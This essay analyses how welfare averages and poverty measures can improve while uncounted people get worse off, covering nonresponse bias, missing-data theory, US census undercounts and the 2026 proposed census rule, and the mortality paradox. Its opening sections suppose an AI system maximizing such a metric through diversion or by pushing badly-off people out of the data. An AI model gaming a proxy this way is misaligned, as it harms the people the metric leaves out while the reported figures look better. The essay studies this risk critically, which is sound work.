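# Optimizing Aggregate Welfare Metrics When the Worst-Off Are Missing from the Data

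## How an average can rise while uncounted people get worse off

A welfare metric is a number that summarizes the measured wellbeing of many people, such as a mean life-satisfaction score or a poverty rate. Governments use these metrics to judge policies, aid agencies use them to direct money, and an AI system can be given one to maximize. The metric is then a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the system's designers care about. Here they care about the welfare of the target population, meaning everyone the objective should serve, whether or not anyone has data on them. The metric includes only the wellbeing of the measured population, which is nearly always smaller. Surveys leave out prisons and hostels, censuses miss people (the 2020 US census undercounted some groups and overcounted others), and some people decline to answer interviewers. The missing group consists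 of the people in the target population who are not in the measured population.

A gap of this kind is a more serious problem when somebody tries to raise an average than when they only use it to describe people, because the average can rise without any improvement in the population as a whole. This can happen through diversion, where a policy moves resources or attention from people outside the data to people inside it. It can also happen through exit, where badly-off people leave the data because of death, refusal, removal or quitting, and the average over those who remain goes up.

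### A population of 1,000

In this example, wellbeing scores range from 0 to 10. A survey reaches 900 people, of whom 850 score 6.2 and 50 score 2.6, so the measured mean is 6.0. The survey misses another 100 people, who would score 3.0, but nobody running it knows that figure. The true mean, which includes them, is 5.7.

Suppose Policy A diverts clinic staff from a shelter that interviewers never visit to neighbourhoods they do visit. Every measured person's score rises by 0.2 points, while the average score of people missing from the data falls from 3.0 to 1.0. The measured mean rises from 6.0 to 6.2, but the true mean falls from 5.70 to 5.68.

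Policy B changes nobody's life, but it makes the 50 people at 2.6 drop out of the survey, for example by moving it online. The measured mean is now the mean of the remaining 850, which is again 6.2.

| | Before | After policy A | After policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People measured | 900 | 900 | 850 |
| Measured mean | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Mean of the missing | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.87 |
| True mean | 5.7 | 5.68 | 5.7 |
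| Measured share below 4 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
| True share below 4 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Someone who looks only at the measured mean cannot distinguish these policies from each other or from a real gain of 0.2 for everybody. In the bottom two rows, the poverty line is a score of 4. Policy A does not reduce measured poverty, while policy B eliminates it.

Following the same individuals over time would reveal the problem with policy B, since none of the 850 has changed, but not the problem with policy A. A follow-up would correctly show that the 900 gained, and it would miss the losses because interviewers don't reach the people who lost.

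The arithmetic behind all this is one identity. Write m for the missing share, here 0.1:

true mean = (1 − m) × measured mean + m × mean of the missing

Survey researchers know this relationship in a rearranged form. In *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, Groves and Couper show that the error in a survey's average equals the nonresponse rate times the difference between the averages for respondents and nonrespondents. In the example, the error starts at 0.1 × (6.0 − 3.0) = 0.3. Policy A raises it to 0.52 by making the missing people worse off relative to everyone else, and policy B raises it to 0.5, mostly by increasing their number.

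The error is large only when both the nonresponse rate and the difference between respondents and nonrespondents are large. Groves and Couper give the example of a survey in which respondents report spending an average of $201 a quarter on clothing. If 5% of the sample fails to respond and would have reported an average of $228, the survey's average is $1.35 too low. If nonresponse rises to 40%, the error is still only $10.80. But if that 40% would have reported an average of $501, the survey's average is $120 too low, an error of 37% of the true average. This is why the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) treats falling response rates as a sign that the potential for bias has grown, not as proof of bias. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, points out that researchers know the nonresponse rate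 but have no measurement of the nonrespondents' mean. In the running example, without further information, researchers know only that this mean lies between 0 and 10, the limits of the scale.

The identity also gives a rule for diversion. The missing share stays put, so the true mean changes by (1 − m) times the gain of the measured minus m times the loss of the missing. Setting the change to zero gives

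break-even loss = (1 − m) × gain / m = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1.8 points

Policy A lowers each missing person's wellbeing by 2.0 points, slightly more than the break-even loss, so the true mean falls. If their scores had fallen to 1.5 instead of 1.0, the true mean would have risen to 5.73 even though 100 people had lost half their wellbeing. The smaller the missing group, the more each member can lose before the true mean falls. With 1% missing, a gain of 0.2 for everyone else outweighs any loss below 19.8 points per missing person, which is more than anyone can lose on a 10-point scale. Complete data would correct a false report about the mean but would not make the mean safe to maximize, and people disagree about what should replace it.

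When k people leave a measured population of n, the measured mean rises by k × (old mean − leavers' mean) / (n − k). For policy B, the rise is 50 × 3.4 / 850 = 0.2. The mean rises whenever the leavers are below average as a group, even if they are not badly off in absolute terms.

### When the measured can stand in for the missing

Analysts routinely fill gaps in data, often with good reason, but whether they may do so depends on why the data are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, identified conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. Statisticians now sort these processes into three classes, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introductory text, illustrates with a weighing scale.

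Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when every value has the same chance of going missing. For example, if a scale's batteries run out, some weights are lost for reasons unrelated to how heavy anything was, so the remaining weights are still a fair sample.

Data are called missing at random (MAR), a confusing name, when the chance of going missing depends only on things that were observed. Suppose a weighing scale fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, the surface type is recorded, and failures are random within each type. The analyst can then analyze each surface type separately. In Groves and Couper's survey example, if respondents and nonrespondents have different employment rates only because some education and race groups respond less, reweighting those groups to their shares of the population removes the bias.

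Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. This happens when a scale fails more often under heavier objects, or when a depression survey misses people who are too depressed to come to the door.

Statisticians have used "missing at random" (MAR) in different senses. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's paper does not mention "missing completely at random" (MCAR), and that his version of MAR is weaker than the one most later writers use, several of whom cite him for it. Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while the later one must hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle once disagreed in print over a data set with no gaps. Heitjan called it missing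 at random, but Diggle said it was not, because the chance of recording a value had depended on the value. Diggle's reading is more useful for a system that will act on repeated rounds of data, since the next round may well have gaps.

Suppose that, in the running example, the 50 measured people at 2.6 and the 100 missing people all live in one poor district, and an analyst knows that 150 people live there. She assumes the data are missing at random (MAR), gives each of the 50 triple weight, and estimates a population mean of 5.66, which is close to the true mean of 5.7.

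Under policy A, the 50 rise to 2.8, their missing neighbours fall to 1.0, and the same correction yields 5.86. The analyst reports a gain of 0.2 for the whole population, although the true mean has fallen. Her method was sound before the policy, but the policy broke the assumption behind it by treating residents of the same district differently according to whether the survey measured them. A weighting scheme that works well while the metric is used only for description can therefore fail once someone optimizes the metric.

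Under Policy B she fails for a different reason, because the district now has no measured residents to give extra weight to. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* that, in general, the full distribution can be recovered only if every kind of person has some chance of being completely observed and that chance can be determined from the data. Under MNAR, with no further assumptions, the quantities of interest are not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine their values.

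### How people come to be absent

Some people are missing from the data because they were never eligible for the survey. Household surveys in poorer countries usually draw their samples from census areas, so anyone the census leaves out cannot be selected. *Addressing Unintentional Exclusion of Vulnerable and Mobile Households in Traditional Surveys* (Thomson, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2020) lists homeless people, refugees, nomads and residents of institutions among those left out. Surveys in richer countries have similar gaps. *A review of excluded groups and non-response in population-based mental health surveys* (Wright, Pagliaro and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 national surveys and found that 14 excluded people with no fixed address, people in hospitals and prisoners. It found no information on these groups for the other two. Response rates don't reflect such exclusions because they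 count only eligible people. New Zealand's survey had the highest response rate of the 16, at 80%, and excluded all three groups.

Even a survey's definition of "household" can leave people out. In Dhaka, Thomson and colleagues surveyed 382 households using a broad definition that included people living on the street or in hostels and counted live-in servants separately from their employers. The definition used by big international survey programmes would have yielded 318.

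Surveys also miss people who are eligible to be included. In the usual two-stage design, staff list the households in an area and interviewers return weeks or months later, after the most mobile households have left. Carr-Hill (2013), in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress*, distinguishes this loss from omission by design and locates it in fragile households, slum populations and areas with security risks.

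Missing people are hardest to notice when a survey or register reaches them but measures them wrongly. One member of a household typically answers the US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, on behalf of every adult in it. Death certificates in the United States sometimes record the wrong race, and *Premature mortality patterns among American Indians in North Dakota, 2010–2019 (pre-pandemic)* reports that American Indian death rates are even higher after adjustment for this. All of those deaths are counted in the overall total, but some are missing from the figure for the group they belong to. Counting how many people the data covers won't reveal such errors, and neither will m, because the errors are in the measured mean.

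Which remedy works depends on why people are missing from the data. Repeated visits may bring in people who were out the first time, but they won't bring in prisoners whom the sampling rules exclude or a woman whose husband has already answered for her.

### Whether the missing are the worst-off

The running example assumes that the missing have half the average wellbeing of everyone else. Anyone who assumes this about a real metric has to show that it holds for that metric. The assumption matters more for exit than for diversion. If well-off people drop out, the measured mean falls and the metric understates average wellbeing. The break-even rule for diversion uses the size of the loss and the missing share, but not how well off the missing were to begin with.

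People whom surveys exclude by definition are often worse off than the people counted. Wright and colleagues collected the few supplementary surveys that covered them. In Great Britain in 1994, 38% of residents in hostels for homeless people had a common mental disorder, compared with 14% of the general population. In American jails, 26% of inmates met the threshold for severe psychological distress, about five times the general rate.

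Nonrespondents are harder to characterize. Heffetz and Reeves (2016), in *Difficulty to Reach Respondents and Nonresponse Bias*, sorted people in large US government surveys by how many attempts it took to reach them. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, unemployment was 8.0% among those who needed one visit and 6.5% among those who needed three or more. Spending was about 5% higher in the hardest-to-reach households. If nonrespondents resemble the hardest-to-reach respondents, the people missing from these surveys are better off than average on both measures. Heffetz and Reeves cite two earlier studies in which records made it possible to test this assumption. The pattern carried over to nonrespondents in one study but mostly did not in the other.

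Surveys also miss some income at the very top. Lustig and Vigorito (2025) review the problem of the "missing rich", in which rich people decline to take part or understate their incomes, and data processors sometimes cap the incomes reported. Leaving out hard-to-reach people can also change comparisons of happiness. Heffetz and Rabin (2013), in *Conclusions Regarding Cross-Group Differences in Happiness Depend on Difficulty of Reaching Respondents*, found that women were happier than men among easy-to-reach Americans, but the reverse was true among hard-to-reach ones.

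Norway has better evidence, because researchers there can link everyone on an invitation list to national registers, including those who never replied. Nilsen, Knapstad and colleagues (2025) did this for 34,925 people in *Non-response bias in the Norwegian Counties Public Health Survey*. People on sickness benefit responded about as often as other workers, but those on a disability pension for a mental disorder were 19% less likely to respond than people of working age without a pension, after adjustment for age, sex and education. Knudsen, Skogen and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Characteristics of participants and nonparticipants in a population based diagnostic survey*. They studied 16,599 invitations to a psychiatric interview, a quarter of which were accepted, and found that people who had used health services for mental health problems were more inclined to take part.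 However, the odds of not taking part were three times as high for people with only primary education as for the most educated. The interview therefore over-represented one disadvantaged group and under-represented another. Everyone invited had also completed an earlier health survey and agreed to further contact, so the people least willing to answer questions were already missing from the invitation list.

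## Who censuses and surveys miss

The Census Bureau (2022) estimated that the 2020 US census undercounted the population by 782,000 people, or 0.24%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate comes from the Post-Enumeration Survey, an independent sample survey whose records the Bureau matches to the census. It can still leave out people missed by both.

The 0.24% is a net undercount, which is how far the census count fell below the estimated true population after erroneous inclusions offset some omissions. The table gives the net error for the main groups, with a minus sign for an undercount. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) reports the share of each group that the census failed to count correctly, before any offsetting, and the table includes this too.

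| Group | Net error 2010 | Net error 2020 | Omitted 2010 | Omitted 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | +0.01% | −0.24% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
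| Children under five | −0.72% | −2.79% | – | – |

The Hispanic undercount more than tripled between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, and the White and Asian overcounts also grew by statistically significant amounts. The National Academies describe substantial increases in the undercounts of Black residents and people on reservations, but the Census Bureau found neither increase statistically significant. Real changes were harder to detect in 2020 because a smaller sample and the pandemic left most of the survey's standard errors 60–80% larger than in 2010.

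The census also undercounted renters by 1.48% and overcounted homeowners by 0.43%. Among Black residents, and among Hispanic residents under 50, the undercount was worse for renters.

The true undercount of young children is probably larger than the table suggests. A second Bureau method, which estimates the population from records of births, deaths and migration, puts the 2020 undercount of children under five at 5.4%. The National Academies generally consider this method more accurate than the survey for age groups. For people aged 18 to 29, the survey shows an undercount, while the records mostly show an overcount. The results probably differ because the survey excludes college dormitories, where the 2020 census had serious problems.

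Unequal errors do more damage than uniform ones when governments use census counts to divide a fixed sum. If a census missed 2% of every group, each group's share would stay the same. According to the National Association of Counties' *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026), census data help determine the distribution of $2.8 trillion a year across 353 federal programs. A group that the census undercounts can therefore lose money to one that it overcounts, without anyone deciding that it should.

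Census errors can also affect the division of seats in Congress. The survey found significant net errors in 14 states in 2020 and in none in 2010. The American Redistricting Project simulated the division of House seats with corrected counts for those 14 states. Florida would have gained three seats instead of one, and Texas three instead of two. Colorado would not have gained its new seat, and Minnesota and Rhode Island would each have had one fewer. The National Academies advise caution about this result because the state estimates come from a national statistical model and some look inconsistent. For example, California and New York both have large Hispanic populations, but the estimates show no significant error in California and a substantial overcount in New York.

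### What the small net error conceals

The Bureau estimated 18.8 million omissions in 2020, about 24 times the net shortfall. The census had records for 323.2 million people in housing units, and 94.4% of those records were correct. Another 2.2%, or about 7.1 million, were erroneous. Duplicates made up 1.6% of all records, and 0.6% had other errors, such as counting a baby born after Census Day. The remaining 3.4%, about 11 million, were imputations, meaning that the Bureau had too little information about a resident and filled in the details statistically. Erroneous and imputed records total about 18.1 million, which offsets nearly all of the omissions.

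Imputed records stand in for some of the omitted people in the total, but the Bureau has no usable information from those people.

The net error follows from two quantities. Write o for the share of the true population that the census omits and c for the share of census records that are correct. The number of people counted correctly equals both (1 − o) × true population and c × census count, so

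census count / true population = (1 − o) / c

For Hispanic residents in 2020 this gives 0.895 / 0.942 = 0.950, a net undercount of 5%. The formula also explains why the table shows the net undercount on reservations rising between 2010 and 2020 even though the omitted share fell slightly. The share of correct records rose from 90.8% to 91.7%, mainly because the Bureau imputed fewer people, so there were fewer extra records to offset the omissions. The net undercount can therefore rise even when the census gets slightly better. An overcounted group still has missing members, since the census omitted 3.5% of non-Hispanic White residents despite a net overcount of 1.64% for that group.

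Counting a homeowner twice can offset missing a renter in a headcount, but it provides no information about how the renter is doing. A welfare survey that reached exactly the people whom the census counted correctly would miss 5.8% of the population, not 0.24%.

Omissions are most common in neighbourhoods where few households return the form themselves, and many of these neighbourhoods have mostly Black or Hispanic residents. When households replied by internet or telephone using the code the Bureau had mailed them, 97% of the resulting records were correct, compared with 87% when an interviewer had to ask a neighbour or landlord. The estimate of 18.8 million omissions excludes anyone missed in nursing homes, other group quarters and remote Alaska, because the Post-Enumeration Survey doesn't cover those places.

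### The proposed rule for the 2030 census

All of these figures count omissions as errors. A government can also choose not to count some residents, as the US government proposed in September 2026. The Census Bureau's proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would change who is counted, where they are counted and which questions are on the census.

The first change is to the apportionment count, which determines each state's share of House seats. In 2020 the Bureau counted foreign citizens living in the United States at the home where they lived and slept most of the time, whatever their legal status. Under the new rule it would count only citizens and lawful permanent residents, who hold green cards. This would exclude unauthorized immigrants and many people who are in the country lawfully. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a consortium campaigning on the proposal,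 lists international students, holders of work visas, refugees and people granted asylum among the lawful residents who would be left out.

Accounts differ on what the exclusion covers. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), from a coalition that lobbies for an accurate census, says it applies to the apportionment count. NACo says the rule would restrict census data collection to citizens and lawful permanent residents. Restricting data collection would do more harm to welfare metrics, because survey designers use census data on the whole population to draw samples and weight results.

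The second change redefines a person's "usual residence" as the place where they "lawfully spent the greatest number of days" between January 3 and April 1. The address would also have to be consistent with tax records, such as income-tax returns and employers' wage statements. The third change would remove questions about race and ethnicity, which the census has asked in some form since 1790, and prevent the Bureau from adding one on sexual orientation. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Officially Moves to Reshape National Political Power* notes that the Bureau also invited comments on adding a question about legal status.

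The government bases its argument on the purpose of the census. The Constitution requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each State" to apportion House seats, which the Census Bureau calls the census's sole constitutional purpose. Since 1790, officials have interpreted "in each State" to mean usual residence, though they have often revised the detailed criteria. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed the Bureau to count federal employees stationed overseas in their home states, saying that usual residence can mean more than physical presence and can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". The Bureau now argues that unauthorized immigrants lack such a tie and so are not "true inhabitants", a phrase Roll Call (2026) quotes from the rule. On race, the Bureau argues that a count for apportionment should be "colorblind" and that questions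 about immaterial characteristics could distort it.

*Franklin* supports the government only in part. It establishes that officials have wide discretion and that allegiance can be relevant, but the Bureau in that case used allegiance to include people who were physically absent. It now wants to use a lack of allegiance to exclude people who are present. The ACLU (2026) argues that the phrase "whole number of persons" rules this out. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* points out that early censuses followed special constitutional instructions about enslaved people and "Indians not taxed", but that no US census has left out residents because of immigration status.

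The effect on seats is uncertain. Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) cites a 2020 Pew Research Center estimate that excluding unauthorized immigrants from the count would have left California, Florida and Texas with one fewer seat each. The 2026 proposal would exclude more people.

Other critics object on grounds of accuracy. Six former directors and acting directors of the Bureau, who served under both parties, signed the Census Project's *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule* (2026), including Robert Groves, whose work with Couper supplied the formula for nonresponse error. They support using tax records to fill gaps, as the Bureau did in 2020, but not to determine where somebody lives. Tax records don't cover everyone, and children are especially likely to be missing. The address on a return may be a post-office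 box or an accountant's office. In a simulation for 2020, 3.7 million returns covering 5.2 million people were not available in time for the legal deadline. Nobody has tested the new definition in the field. If the Bureau applied it strictly, it would rely on records that are weakest for young children, whom the census already undercounts.

The largest figure in the debate, 38 million people, comes from the Coalition on Human Needs, an advocacy group that wants the government to withdraw the rule. *Proposed Census Rule Could Leave 38 Million Low-Income People Uncounted* (2026) starts from a Census Bureau study that found tax-agency records for 88.5% of people in 2020. The other 11.5% comes to about 38 million. This is better read as a rough ceiling than as a forecast, because it assumes that the Bureau would refuse to count anyone without a tax record, and the Bureau has not explained how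 it would treat such people. Some of them may have records that researchers failed to link to them. Many are probably poor, since people with very low incomes often don't have to file a return, but the 88.5% figure does not measure the incomes of the rest.

Without the race and ethnicity questions, the Bureau also could not produce the racial and ethnic rows of the table above in the same way for 2030, because it calculates a group's net undercount by comparing its census count with its estimated true size. A larger undercount of Hispanic residents could then go unnoticed. The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual sample survey, would still collect data on race. But Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional staff director for census oversight, told Axios that these data are too coarse for enforcing civil rights law and that the census supplies the benchmark for other samples.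 The Insights Association, the trade body for market research, also warns in its *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) of "significant costs and huge risk" for industries that rely on survey data.

Census advocates told Michigan Public that the proposal could also discourage people, especially Latino residents, from responding, even if the government never carries it out. The Census Bureau's research has found that a citizenship question is likely to make the count less accurate.

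The proposal is still pending, and in early December Hands Off Our Census listed no final rule among the steps toward 2030. The Bureau received 149,928 comments by the November 2 deadline. The Census Project reports that most opposed the rule, though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 2027 and the exact questions by April 2028. Lawsuits are likely if the rule becomes final, and an administration taking office in 2029 could reverse it. Missouri had already sued to have unauthorized immigrants removed from the numbers, but a judge dismissed the case at the state's request once the proposal appeared (Schneider 2026, *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants*).

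If the Bureau adopts the rule, the people it excludes will not appear in the undercount, because an undercount is a shortfall from the population that a census sets out to count. The government can argue that excluding them is correct for apportionment. But a welfare objective meant to serve everyone living in the country would still include them, and its designers could not rely on official coverage rates to reveal that they are missing from the data.

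### People outside the sampling frame

Surveys also miss homeless, institutionalized and displaced people who are not in the sampling frame, the list or map from which a survey draws its sample. The official US poverty rate, for example, excludes prisoners and people sleeping on the street.

Carr-Hill estimated how many people development surveys miss, either by design or because interviewers reach them too rarely. His total is in the low hundreds of millions worldwide, and he argues that these people make up a large part of the world's poorest. The estimate is necessarily rough, because whatever makes these groups hard to survey also makes them hard to count.

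Leaving out roughly this many people could substantially lower a measured poverty rate. Suppose a region has 6 billion people, surveys represent 5.8 billion of them, and 15% of those are poor. If all of the missing 200 million are poor too, the true rate is 17.8%. The surveys would miss only about 3% of the population but almost a fifth of the poor.

Where a census is old or unreliable, planners often use gridded population maps. These divide the land into small squares and estimate how many people live in each, usually by spreading census totals over an area using satellite images. Governments and aid agencies use the maps to place clinics and plan disaster relief, and survey designers sometimes use them as sampling frames.

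Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, checked five widely used population maps against resettlement counts from 307 dams in 35 countries. When a large dam floods a valley, its builders have to resettle the residents, and they report how many people they moved. All five maps showed too few people, by 53% in the most accurate map and 84% in the least accurate.

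This doesn't mean that half of the world's rural people are missing from population totals. The maps divide census totals among grid squares, so they may have put some of the valley's residents in nearby squares. River valleys may also be more crowded than the land around them, and compensation gives people a reason to register as residents. But whichever explanation is right, an agency that used one of these maps to plan services for a particular valley would have planned for far too few people.

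### Whether the missing are poor, rich or ill

The coverage figures so far do not measure wellbeing. A census records where people live, how old they are and a few other characteristics, but not how their lives are going. The 2020 census undercounted Hispanic residents by 4.99%, but this does not by itself show that the people it missed had low wellbeing or were worse off than the Hispanic residents it counted.

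Undercounting a group may also have little effect on a national average. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of the population and scores 1 point lower than everyone else on a 10-point scale, and the census undercounts it by 5%. If the people missed are typical of the group, a national mean weighted to census counts is less than 0.01 points too high. If instead a survey misses 10.5% of the group and those people score 3 points below its other members, the group's own mean is about 0.3 points too high. Which case applies depends on how the missing people differ from the group's counted members, which coverage rates don't measure.

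Korinek, Mistiaen and Ravallion (2006), in *Survey Nonresponse and the Distribution of Income*, studied households that did not take part in the US Current Population Survey. The survey had no income data for these households, so the researchers compared response rates across areas with different income distributions. They estimated that the chance of taking part fell steadily as income rose, which suggests that the households that refuse are disproportionately rich. Correcting for this raised the estimates of average income and inequality appreciably but made little difference to the poverty rate.

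Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2019) used the same survey in *Trouble in the Tails?* but reached a different result. They studied people who took part but did not answer the earnings questions, and linked the survey to administrative records of what many of them earned. Nonresponse was highest among people with very low and very high earnings. The researchers rejected the common assumption that earnings are missing at random (MAR).

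The two findings are compatible because one concerns households that turn the interviewer away and the other concerns workers who skip one question. The second study has more direct evidence because it uses observed earnings, while the first infers incomes from differences between areas. But low earnings are an imperfect sign of poverty, since a part-time worker may live with a well-paid spouse. Neither study covers people outside the sampling frame, such as prisoners.

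A U-shaped pattern, in which a survey misses both poor and rich people, can leave the average looking accurate. If a survey misses one person who earns $10,000 and another who earns $110,000, and everyone else earns $60,000 on average, the mean doesn't change, but the count of poor people is one too low. The missing rich person offsets the missing poor one only in statistics that add the two together, just as duplicates offset omissions in a census total.

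Evidence on health more consistently suggests that the missing are worse off. In *Total and cause specific mortality among participants and non-participants of population based health surveys* (2005), Jousilahti, Salomaa and colleagues followed 54,372 Finns invited to take part in health surveys. Those who did not take part died at about twice the rate of those who did. This fits the Norwegian findings on disability pensions, though not those from the psychiatric interview, whose subject may have attracted people with mental health problems.

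A single survey can understate a population's income, because rich households refuse to take part, and overstate its health, because sick people don't reply. Its estimate of self-reported wellbeing could be too high or too low, and is harder to check because registers record earnings, pensions, diagnoses and deaths for people who never answer a survey, but not life-satisfaction scores.

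## When death or exclusion improves the figures

Suppose that the 50 people who score 2.6 in the example of 1,000 die instead of dropping out of the survey. The measured mean rises to 6.2, as it did under policy B, but this time the true mean also rises, from 5.70 to 5.86, because it covers only people who are alive. A complete survey would have shown that the rise under policy B was misleading, but here it would confirm that the mean among the living had risen. Better data collection therefore cannot settle whether a metric should still include people who have died.

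### The mortality paradox

Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, describe a "glaring paradox" in all the commonly used measures of poverty, which fall when a poor person dies. This can happen without anyone intending it, because poor people die younger than rich people almost everywhere. If two countries have the same births and incomes, but the poor die at 50 in one and at 70 in the other, the first will report less poverty.

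The simplest of these measures is the headcount ratio, the share of people below a poverty line. It belongs to a family of indices that the economists Foster, Greer and Thorbecke proposed in 1984. For N people with incomes y and a poverty line z, the Foster–Greer–Thorbecke (FGT) index is

P = (1/N) × the sum, over poor people only, of ((z − y) / z)^α

Each poor person contributes their shortfall, as a fraction of the poverty line, raised to a power α that the analyst chooses. If α is 0, every poor person contributes 1 and the index is the headcount ratio. If α is 1, the index is the average shortfall, with non-poor people counting as zero. Higher values give extra weight to the very poor.

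Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) point out in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox* that an FGT index with α above 0 can rise or fall when poor people die, so Kanbur and Mukherjee go too far in applying the paradox to the whole family. The index is an average, so a death lowers it only if that person's contribution was above the average. For three people with incomes of 20, 9 and 2 and a poverty line of 10, the index with α = 2 is 0.217. It rises to 0.32 if the person on 9 dies and falls to 0.005 if the person on 2 dies.

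Giving more weight to the worst-off also increases the apparent gain when they disappear from the data. If an analyst chooses α = 2 to give the poorest priority, the death of the poorest person cuts the index by 98%, while the headcount ratio falls by only a quarter, from 2/3 to 1/2.

Kanbur and Mukherjee fix the problem by keeping the dead in the population until the age they could reasonably have reached, a normative lifespan L of around 80 years. The index then covers everyone born in the last L years, alive or dead. To show the effect, they assume that people's incomes never change and that a newborn with the same income replaces each person who dies. If people at some income level live for l years, the index includes L / l people, rounded up to a whole number, for each one alive at that level.

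Suppose one living person is poor, another is not, and L is 80. The ordinary headcount is 50% however early the poor die, because another poor person replaces each one who dies. The adjusted population also includes dead people who would still be under 80. If the non-poor live for 80 years and the poor for 40, it includes the two living people and one dead poor person, so the adjusted poverty rate is 2/3. If the poor live for only 20 years, it includes three dead poor people and the rate is 4/5.

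The rounding is a flaw because the adjusted rate is 2/3 when the poor live anywhere from 40 to just under 80 years, so the index would not change if they lived to 79 instead of 40. Without rounding, the rate in this example is 80 / (80 + l), where l is the lifespan of the poor. This matches the rounded rate at 20 and 40 years but falls to 57% at 60.

### How poor to count the dead

The repair requires some decisions that cannot be made from the data alone. One is which dead people to include. Kanbur and Mukherjee ask whether deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages should add to poverty today. Assuming a lifespan of 80 years excludes those deaths, though they accept that the exact number is arbitrary. Another decision is what income to assign to somebody who has died. Using their last income is easy, but it assumes that a poor person who died at 30 would have stayed poor.

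Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012), in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, propose a much lower figure, the "welfare-neutral" income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. They argue that an early death is itself a severe deprivation, which a measure leaves out if it treats the death as neutral. In Belgian data, assigning past incomes to the missing raised poverty rates by about one point, while assigning the welfare-neutral income raised them by six or seven.

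Their 2016 paper repeats the exercise for people aged 60 and over in 11 European countries, with 2007 data. It adds the people who would have been alive if everyone had lived as long as the highest income class of their sex and country. The researchers had no death rates by income, so they estimated them from life expectancy by education. The table shows the headcount ratio for four of the countries.

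| Country | Unadjusted | Missing given past income | Missing given welfare-neutral income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 24.5% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Portugal | 24.9% | 25.5% | 27.8% |
| Czech Republic | 5.5% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| Sweden | 10.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

The adjustment is at most 1.7 points when it uses past incomes, though this is enough to put Estonia above Portugal. It ranges from 2.9 to 14 points when it uses welfare-neutral incomes. Among older Czechs, women are about three times as likely as men to be poor in the unadjusted figures, but after the welfare-neutral adjustment the poverty rate is 24.3% for men and 14.4% for women.

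The last column is hard to read as a poverty rate. The welfare-neutral income is only €77 a year in the Czech Republic, so the index counts every missing person as poor, including those who were rich. This is close to giving each death a floor score, and the headcount becomes the share of people who are poor or missing through early death. This share may well be useful to know, but a government could reduce it without raising anybody's income.

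The choice between the two columns depends on what the index is for. If it should measure poverty without being distorted by who survives, the right income to assign the dead is what they would have had if they had lived. The 2016 paper proves that only under this condition is an adjusted index unaffected by changes in death rates. If the index should also count early death as a harm, it should rise when death rates rise.

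Baland, Decerf and Cassan (2019), in *"Too Young to Die"*, take the second view but reject invented incomes, because the results depend on the assumptions behind those incomes. They also object to defining the missing by comparison with a group that lives longer. If some children in that group die too, someone who dies at 80 can count as missing while a child who dies at five does not.

The apparently simpler solution of averaging the poverty rate with a measure of early death fails because the poverty rate still covers only the living, so it improves when poor people die. Baland and colleagues show this with three societies in which two children are born every year, newborns are never poor, and nobody lives beyond the age of one. In the first society, both one-year-olds are poor. In the second, one is poor and the other has died, and in the third, both have died. The poverty rates among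 the living are 1/2, 1/3 and 0, and the shares who died too young are 0, 1/4 and 1/2. The averages are therefore 0.25, 0.29 and 0.25. The first death makes the index worse and the second makes it better, although each replaces a poor child with a dead one.

Their alternative adds the years people spend in extreme poverty to the years they lose by dying before 50. A newborn in 2014 who faced that year's conditions throughout life could expect to spend 8.2 years in extreme poverty and lose another 3.8 years to early death. The lost years make up almost a third of the total, so they conclude that ignoring early death understates world deprivation by at least 30%. "World" here means 124 low- and middle-income countries with 79% of the world's people.

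Treating 30% as a minimum depends on two value judgements. The first is that only deaths before 50 count as early. Raising the threshold to 80 increases the share of lost years to more than 60%. The second is that losing a year of life is at least as bad as spending one in extreme poverty. The paper's argument for this is that very few poor people would rather be dead.

Between 1990 and 2000, extreme poverty in Botswana fell from 33.6% to 29.5%, while life expectancy fell from 63.6 years to 45.6 as AIDS spread. A government that looked only at the poverty rate would have called the decade a success. These figures don't show how much of the fall in poverty came from deaths among the poor, since the survivors' incomes may also have risen.

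### Average utilitarianism and the people below the mean

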